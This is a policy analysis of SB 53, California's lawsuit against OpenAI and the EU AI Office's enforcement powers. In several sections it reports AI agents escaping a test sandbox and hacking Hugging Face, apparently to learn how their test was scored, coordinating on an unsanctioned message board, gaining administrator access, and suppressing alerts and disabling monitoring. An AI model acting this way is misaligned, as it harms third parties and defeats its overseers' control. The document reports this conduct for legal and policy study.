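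SB 53 still goes beyond what Lindberg thinks accountability requires, because it punishes a developer for bad conduct as well as for giving a poor account of its conduct. But the developer largely defines bad conduct in its own framework.

### What legislators cut

Earlier versions of the bill, from summer 2025, would have given outsiders considerably more. The comparison below draws on the September briefing and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025), which describes the bill as of July.

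| Subject | Earlier versions | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments for internal deployment | Published, with redactions | Confidential summaries |
| Outside testing before release | When and how much access testers had, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer imposed | "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" |
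| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| False statements | No good-faith exemption | Good-faith exemption |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |

The cut to the rules on outside testing has had less attention than the cut to the fine, but it may matter as much. Under the July text, developers would have routinely disclosed much of the information about outside testers that British parliamentarians had to request from Google. A developer can probably comply with the enacted text by writing a sentence or two about outside testing.

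Legislators also strengthened the bill in places. After July, they added an express duty to comply with the published framework and a separate ban on false claims of compliance. The complaint against OpenAI depends on the duty to comply. When the Public Press asked who had requested the cuts, staff for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that they were "unable to answer these questions".

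### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in the first week of February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In effect, OpenAI judged the model capable of facilitating significant harm through hacking. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level.

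Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these safeguards protect against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that the "high" rating was enough to require them. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had written that the safeguards applied when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

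The framework's wording seems to favour the critics. By Nolan's account, it requires the safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, so GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed them. OpenAI's reply also suggests this, since the company could have quoted the framework if it clearly set two conditions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

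OpenAI's reading fits the apparent purpose of the rule. A model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything, so it is sensible to worry most about models that combine hacking skill with independence. But OpenAI could easily have made that combination an explicit condition in the framework before releasing the model.

Even if OpenAI read the rule correctly, it also had to be right that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of its threshold for long-range autonomy. It said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, which stand in for something the company cannot measure directly, and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy, but it released the model despite that uncertainty. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model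 had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of OpenAI's threshold, but the earlier model's results make the absence of a demonstration a weak reason to do without safeguards.

Under SB 53, ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework would be a better defense against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of failing to comply with the framework. If the Attorney General accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its compliance, the company could invoke the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, and unclear wording would make a mistaken reading look more reasonable. But that exemption covers only statements. Failure to comply with the framework is a separate violation, with no exemption for a developer that sincerely misread its own document, so a court would have to decide what the framework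 required.

Only the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could bring such a case to court. A representative of his office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. The office later confirmed a formal investigation into a different matter, the break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information from OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and mentioned that the office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly. In November the state sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered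 the public* (2026).

The Midas Project cannot itself sue under SB 53. If the Attorney General's office never comments on the complaint, the group cannot tell whether the office found it weak or never took it up, though prosecutors have good reasons to keep inquiries confidential.

### Developers who write their own rules

OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant, chose the tests that showed whether the model met its conditions, and published its interpretation alongside the release. If courts accept such clarifications, a developer can in practice amend its framework as soon as it becomes inconvenient, without calling the change an amendment or giving the justification that the Act requires. Some clarifications are honest, but outsiders can rarely distinguish them from amendments, because the only difference is what the drafters originally meant.

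The Midas Project also had a case only because OpenAI had tied specific safeguards to a specific rating, instead of promising "appropriate" ones. The Act therefore makes it risky for developers to be precise, and a company lawyer who has followed the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might well advise a vaguer framework next time. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the Act's minimum as adopting a plan of one's choice, communicating honestly about it and changing it as needed. Vague drafting makes this low standard even easier to meet.

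Contract law partly addresses this problem by letting a court read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it when the court cannot otherwise resolve the ambiguity. SB 53 contains no such rule, and a judge might hesitate to apply one in a case about penalties. The Legislature could add a rule that the stricter reasonable reading of a framework applies until the developer publishes an amendment. Developers could still choose and relax their own standards, but they would have to relax them openly before releasing the model. This rule too would encourage vague promises, so the Legislature would also need to require thresholds specific enough for an outsider to apply.

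### Does a $1 million fine deter?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the company will have to pay, *F* is the total penalty and *G* is the gain. SB 53 caps *F* at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company subject to the penalty, with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

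A company that has already written its release report saves almost nothing by failing to post it, so even a small fine may be enough to make it publish. Violations are harder to deter when a company's framework requires safeguards that would delay a release. Suppose that a two-week delay would cost the company with $500 million in annual revenue 5% of its revenue for those two weeks, or about $960,000, and that the chance of paying a penalty is one in four. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost of a single violation is at most $250,000, which is less than the cost of the delay. The Attorney General would have to prove four violations for the expected fine to exceed that cost. Under the earlier $10 million maximum, one violation would have been enough, because the expected fine could have reached $2.5 million.

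Larger companies are harder to deter because the maximum fine does not rise with revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the same assumptions give a gain of about $19 million. To deter it, the Attorney General would need 77 violations at $1 million each, or eight at $10 million. The Act does not define how to count violations or state that each day of non-compliance is a new one. SB 1047 avoided some of this difficulty by tying its fines to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, with a maximum of 10% for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, these would have been $10 million and $30 million.

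A developer pays a fine only if someone discovers the conduct, the Attorney General sues, and a court finds a violation. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case discovery was easy, because OpenAI had disclosed both the rating and its reading of the rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of discovery is 90%, the chance of a suit is 30%, and the state's chance of winning is 50%. The overall chance of a fine is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%, and the expected cost of a $1 million fine is $135,000. Ambiguity helps a developer because if unclear drafting halves the state's chance of winning, it also halves the expected fine.

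The state has modest resources for enforcement. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes an earlier version of the bill, which gave the Attorney General more to do, and reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. The Attorney General has since announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Employees may also make violations more likely to be discovered, since the Act protects some of those who report them.

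The Act imposes penalties of up to $1 million for missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and departures from a framework. It does not set a price for deaths, and it preserves whatever liability a developer has under other laws. Critics misdescribe the penalty when they divide the $1 million maximum by the 50 casualties in the definition of a catastrophe to get $20,000 per life. The Public Press repeats this calculation.

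The formula also leaves out consequences of a lawsuit that may matter more to a large developer than the fine. A suit brings bad publicity and can force a company to hand over internal documents that other plaintiffs may want. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, who criticised gaps in the bill, told the Public Press that without a financial penalty companies would have no reason to comply, and that even a low fine sends a message. She is probably right about paperwork, but the fine itself is too small to make much difference when compliance would delay a flagship model.

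### Internal deployment and the next round of rules

Developers do not have to publish a report until they release a model, so they can use a powerful one internally for months without telling the public. The July version of SB 53 would have narrowed this gap by requiring them to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The argument for this is that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, for instance if a model learns to get round its developer's oversight. Under the Act as it stands, developers send only summaries of those assessments, and only to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer that did no assessment would have nothing to summarise, though it might then be breaching its own framework, which must cover catastrophic risk from internal use.

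The Legislature's reason for secrecy was that such documents could contain information that threatens public safety. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a security flaw, but a weaker one for withholding that a company is using an unreleased model, which capability thresholds the model has crossed and which safeguards apply. A short public notice with those three items would let outsiders ask informed questions without helping attackers much.

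OpenAI asked California for a different change to SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. This would fill a gap, because the Act's incident rules mostly concern deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and a model can do a lot of damage to another company's computers without hurting anyone. But a developer could monitor its models carefully without telling the public anything.

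The request was a reversal for OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thinks costly monitoring rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary. SB 53's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, which weakens the worry about a moat. OpenAI's proposal remains a request for legislation, and in November Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

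Other states have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The bill that awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in September 2025 was tougher than SB 53 in several respects. It allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, let state officials read most redacted passages and required companies to report incidents that increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The enacted law may have different terms. The Carnegie writers describe New York's framework as similar to California's and inspired by it.

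Federal law could override all of these state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting. The dispute in Washington has been over proposals to block state rules. In November 2025 Bonta joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general against one of them, a provision proposed for the annual defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). By the end of September 2026 his office counted three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI, and he had opposed all of them. He had also joined other attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI developers itself. These positions are compatible because Congress could set a national minimum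 and let states demand more.

SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when the Carnegie writers were advising California on implementing it. If Congress preempted the law without replacing it, a developer that ignored its own safety framework would no longer risk even a $1 million state fine for doing so.

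## California's lawsuit against OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under two laws much older than SB 53, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The case concerns a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack inside an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test, according to KQED.

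California's lawsuit addresses the security failure and also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how it ran such tests, so it is partly a case about safety claims.

### From disclosure to subpoena

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and called it "unprecedented", according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's incident rules probably did not require OpenAI to report it, but the company had little chance of keeping it secret because Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. OpenAI later described the attack as a "warning shot" for the world. According to the Los Angeles Times, it promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and much more spending on stopping misbehaviour quickly.

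On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman asking OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These include records of earlier break-ins by its agents, any notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves, staff complaints and recommendations about safeguards, and the names of employees who knew about any of this. The letter did not oblige OpenAI to hand anything over, but it warned of court sanctions for destroying evidence. That warning would make it harder for OpenAI to claim that any later deletion was innocent.

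The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, and to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. A developer that stops testing whether its models can hack has less basis for claims about how dangerous they are, but a temporary halt still seems fair to ask of a company that had not noticed its agents leaving.

Alabama then issued its own subpoena, which it announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had not signed the joint letter, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September covering OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents in general. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company looked forward to providing information. He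 added that since July it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, kept reviewing what its models had done, notified affected organisations and published its findings (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). That review had already found unexpected contact between OpenAI's agents and the websites of two federal agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

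Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena.

### What the state has to prove

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office sues OpenAI Group PBC, the company, and OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls it under a restructuring tied to a 2025 agreement with Attorney General Rob Bonta. The state can add up to 100 other defendants once it identifies them.

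California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. To prove that a statement was fraudulent, the Attorney General has to show that it was likely to deceive members of the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive them or that anyone relied on the statement and lost money. A company can therefore break this law with a false statement that it sincerely believed, whereas under SB 53 a developer is not liable for a false statement that it made reasonably and in good faith.

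A practice is "unlawful" if it violates another law. The state alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This part of the case could be hard to prove because computer-crime laws generally apply to someone who knowingly enters a system without permission, and OpenAI maintains that nobody at the company knew. One test California courts have used for "unfair" practices weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness.

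OpenAI might also object that remarks about its research are part of a public debate and not advertising. Nike made a similar argument after a Californian accused it of lying about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations can count as commercial speech, even when it makes them in press releases and letters to defend its reputation. The decision helps California, since much of what AI developers say about safety consists of such statements. The parties settled before any trial on whether Nike's statements were false.

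A public nuisance harms or interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. California has to show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of it. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs any social value the testing has. What OpenAI knew may matter more for this claim than for the unfair-competition claim. When a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance in 2017, it required proof that they had promoted the paint for use in homes while actually knowing that it was hazardous.

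The nuisance claim looks like the harder of the two. The attack on Hugging Face hit one company directly, and harms that would affect a whole community, such as attacks on power grids or hospitals, have not happened. California can reply that a court can order someone to remove a danger before it causes a disaster, but it will have to convince a judge that the danger remains after OpenAI's changes.

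No court has ruled on either claim. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after being served to answer or challenge a complaint, so OpenAI's formal response is not due before mid-December. Bonta repeated in his newsletter on 22 November that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

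### OpenAI's assurances and the state's account

The allegation of deception depends on a contrast between what OpenAI told the public and what happened in its research systems.

| OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | What the state says was true |
|---|---|
| Experimental tests took place under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
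| Test environments were secure enough to stop models from doing damage outside | The environment was flawed and exploitable, and OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous |
| OpenAI monitored its models robustly | Its monitoring had alarming gaps, and in October the company itself reported that internal agents could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off |
| OpenAI applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections during training and experiments, and did not follow its own internal policies |

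The assurances in the table are the state's paraphrases, and a court will look at OpenAI's exact words. "Constant oversight" is a statement of fact that can be checked against monitoring logs. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, that admission may be the state's best evidence.

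"Robust" and "appropriate" are judgements, and OpenAI can argue that no reasonable person would treat them as precise promises. It also had a sensible reason to remove some protections, because a model that refuses every request to hack will seem harmless in a hacking test, whatever it could do without the refusals. But that reason holds only if the environment around the model is secure.

The words "ignored or missed" cover two situations. If someone at OpenAI saw that agents were reaching the internet and let the test continue, the company knew its assurances were false. If the warnings were logged but nobody read them, the company was careless. The state can win on the fraudulent-practice theory in either case, so its lawyers have good reason to wait to choose between them until they have seen the company's internal messages.

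Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its report about disabled monitoring and a later research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. The state also cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as a sign that the company understood the risk. Like the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the case may tempt developers to say less in public. That would be a loss, because outsiders learn about many such incidents only from the developers. But the state is suing over assurances that it considers false, and a company that had described its monitoring accurately would have much less to fear from reporting gaps in it later.

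### More than 80 losses of control

The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

Neither OpenAI nor the Attorney General's Office has published a list of the 80 incidents or defined what counts as one, so outsiders can't tell what the number means. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office has called it one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", a phrase that makes the other cases sound like attacks. The complaint alleges only that OpenAI lost control, and IBTimes UK rightly warns that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count might include an agent that looked up a public web page without permission, as well as the agents that broke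 into Hugging Face.

The state alleges that in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. It also alleges that groups of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Myrow reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the company says it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

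The state also accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts that the state calls self-serving, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's Office several times.

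Both accounts could be accurate, because an investigator can attend several briefings without getting the documents that a subpoena demands. OpenAI must have told the state something new, since the figure of more than 80 was not public. But a total alone is of limited use to an investigator who needs to know what each agent did, who noticed and how long that took. In OpenAI's favour, California sued less than seven weeks after the September subpoena, and large companies often hand over documents in stages over months.

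Pusateri responded publicly for OpenAI on the day Bonta filed the suit. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) and the Associated Press together report most of the statement. Pusateri said that since the Hugging Face incident OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what it calls misaligned activity, meaning conduct by a model that departs from the company's instructions or goals. According to the statement, OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent report, notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for identifying misaligned activity. Pusateri also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment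 seriously and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's Office to share information and advance practical safety standards for the whole industry.

OpenAI is right that it is not alone, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own systems hacked into places they should not have. This may be a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, but it is a weak defence, because the attack was easier to foresee if every major lab knew that agents might do this. OpenAI's reply also deals almost entirely with what it did after July, while the allegation of deception is mostly about what it said before then.

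### What METR saw and what the state received

The independent report Pusateri mentioned is presumably the one published in August by METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how their test was scored, whereas the attorneys general had written, based on press reports, that the agents wanted to steal an answer key to cheat on it.

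METR almost certainly needed detailed records from OpenAI to study the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. If the state's account of the subpoena answers is right, METR, a small non-profit with no legal powers, learned far more about the incident than California's Attorney General obtained by subpoena. A company's lawyers have reasons to prefer sharing information with an evaluator, because the company can agree the scope of the work in advance and the evaluator cannot impose fines. Anything the company gives a prosecutor may also become evidence against it.

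METR investigated what the agents did and why, while the state wants to know what people at OpenAI knew about earlier escapes and whether anyone had asked for better monitoring. Transcripts of the agents' behaviour will not establish either. OpenAI could therefore respond generously to METR and still leave the state's main questions unanswered.

OpenAI's openness with METR became connected to the state's case. IBTimes UK reports that the state also puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700.

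### The penalty and the other remedies

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation and both defendants are liable for all of them, the total is:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation. But the Unfair Competition Law does not define a violation, so the total depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations.

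| What counts as one violation | Number | Total for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each hostile action that Hugging Face recorded | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading assurance (invented figure) | 1 million | $5 billion |

The last row is more realistic than it looks, because California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a misleading statement reached or the number of times a company made it. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures, as separate violations and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each.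 Judges may set a lower amount per violation, and they consider how serious and wilful the conduct was and how much money the defendant has. What OpenAI's managers knew could therefore affect the size of the penalty, even though the state can win without proving it.

California also wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits the court finds it made through the misconduct. The amount has no fixed limit, but the state would have to connect particular profits to unsafe testing or misleading assurances. One of the two models in the July test was unreleased and had presumably earned little or nothing. The state might argue instead that skimping on oversight let OpenAI release products sooner. For example, if better monitoring would have delayed a product by two weeks, and the product made $50 million a week in profit, the gain would be $100 million, or 250 times the $400,000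 penalty. OpenAI would dispute each of the numbers used to calculate the gain.

California is seeking an injunction that would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI could not rewrite an injunction the way it can rewrite its safety framework. If it disobeyed, it would risk being held in contempt, as well as further penalties of up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately. A judge would have to define "adequate monitoring" precisely enough to enforce, probably with help from technical experts, and find a way to check that OpenAI was complying. If that worked, the order would give other developers a concrete standard to compare themselves with, though it would bind only OpenAI.

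### What discovery could reveal

If the case goes ahead, the state will gain access to OpenAI's records through discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can demand evidence from the other. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened".

Discovery can reach further than any disclosure duty in SB 53 because the investigator decides what to ask for. The state can demand the drafts of a model report, the messages between the people who wrote it and the test logs available to them. It can also question employees under oath. An engineer who had asked for better monitoring in May could testify about who received the request and what they replied. Such evidence could show whether OpenAI ignored the warning signs or missed them.

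An investigative subpoena already gives the Attorney General some of this power, but he has to ask a court to enforce it if the recipient does not comply. In a lawsuit, a judge already supervises the exchange of evidence and can fine a party that withholds documents or, in extreme cases, decide disputed points against it.

The public may see much less than the state does. OpenAI can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, which may include much of its internal investigation if lawyers directed it. It can also ask the judge to seal trade secrets and security details, and some of those requests will be justified, since a full description of how the agents escaped could help attackers. Myrow, who has covered many cases against Silicon Valley companies, says such cases can reveal what happens inside the companies if the parties don't settle before trial. A settlement could still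 include an injunction, but the documents might stay with the Attorney General's Office.

### Other suits and the federal inquiry

California's suit is one of several that try to hold AI developers to account under general laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including public nuisance, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The misrepresentation claim normally requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, which California's main theory does not. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot by November. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to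 stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They also rely on California's law against unfair business practices, but as private plaintiffs they must show that they lost money or property, which Bonta does not have to do. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, has opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs over the dangers their technology poses to consumers. The inquiry covers more companies than California's case does, but Myrow notes that such inquiries can take years.

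## The European AI Office's first demands for information

The European Union supervises AI developers continuously through the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The Office routinely receives safety documents from developers and can question them without suspecting that anything has gone wrong. California's Attorney General, by contrast, began formally questioning OpenAI after its agents had attacked another company. The AI Office enforces the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

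During that year the Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers discussed how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. In March 2026 an official said that the large developers had been hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act already required (Bertuzzi 2026). In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not given it access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no statutory power to demand a model, had already tested Mythos.

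### What the Act requires

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and calls that company the model's provider. Article 53 gives every provider four main duties, which the Commission sets out in its *General FAQ* and elsewhere:

- keep technical documentation about the model and its development, and give it to the AI Office on request;
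- give information to businesses that build the model into their own products;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training.

Only the last of these obliges the provider to publish anything.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. The Commission lists biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks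 in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Unlike California's law, the Act sets no minimum number of casualties.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published in July 2025, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

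A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. For each model with systemic risk, it must also send a model report justifying its view that the remaining risk is acceptable. The report is normally due by the time the model reaches the European market, but a company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report first. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, such as five days after the company learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

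Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect more requests, and more detailed ones, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

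A signatory to the Code still chooses many of its own risk thresholds, as a developer does in California. But it has to justify them to officials who can ask further questions, so the Code comes closer to answerability in Bovens's sense than the Seoul commitments did.

### From a request to a recall

The Commission's powers that began on 2 August 2026 increase in severity, but it does not have to use them in order.

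The Commission's mildest enforcement step is a request for information. Article 91 lets it ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and specify the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

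If a provider's answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may also go straight to an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint outsiders to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets procedural rules for this access. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do, since such logs could let the provider read the test questions and adjust the model to pass them. When the Commission checks whether an expert is independent,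 it must look at the expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This check may shorten the list of candidates considerably, because many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

The third step is Article 93, which allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Read literally, the text requires such a concern before the Commission can ask for better safeguards, but not before it can ask for a recall. Any measure must still be necessary and appropriate, which should rule out a recall over a minor fault. A provider can avoid such a request by offering safeguards of its own, which the Commission can then make binding.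 The provider would then be unable to withdraw a voluntary safety promise at will, the way Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

The July rules let the Commission act sooner, by temporarily keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. A provider might challenge this power in court because it appears in the procedural rules, while the corresponding article of the Act provides only for requests.

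### Silence and misleading answers

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request or refusing access, but Article 101 contains no such reduction. Christoph's figures match the Act's separate fines for misinforming the authorities about AI *systems*, the products that companies build on models.

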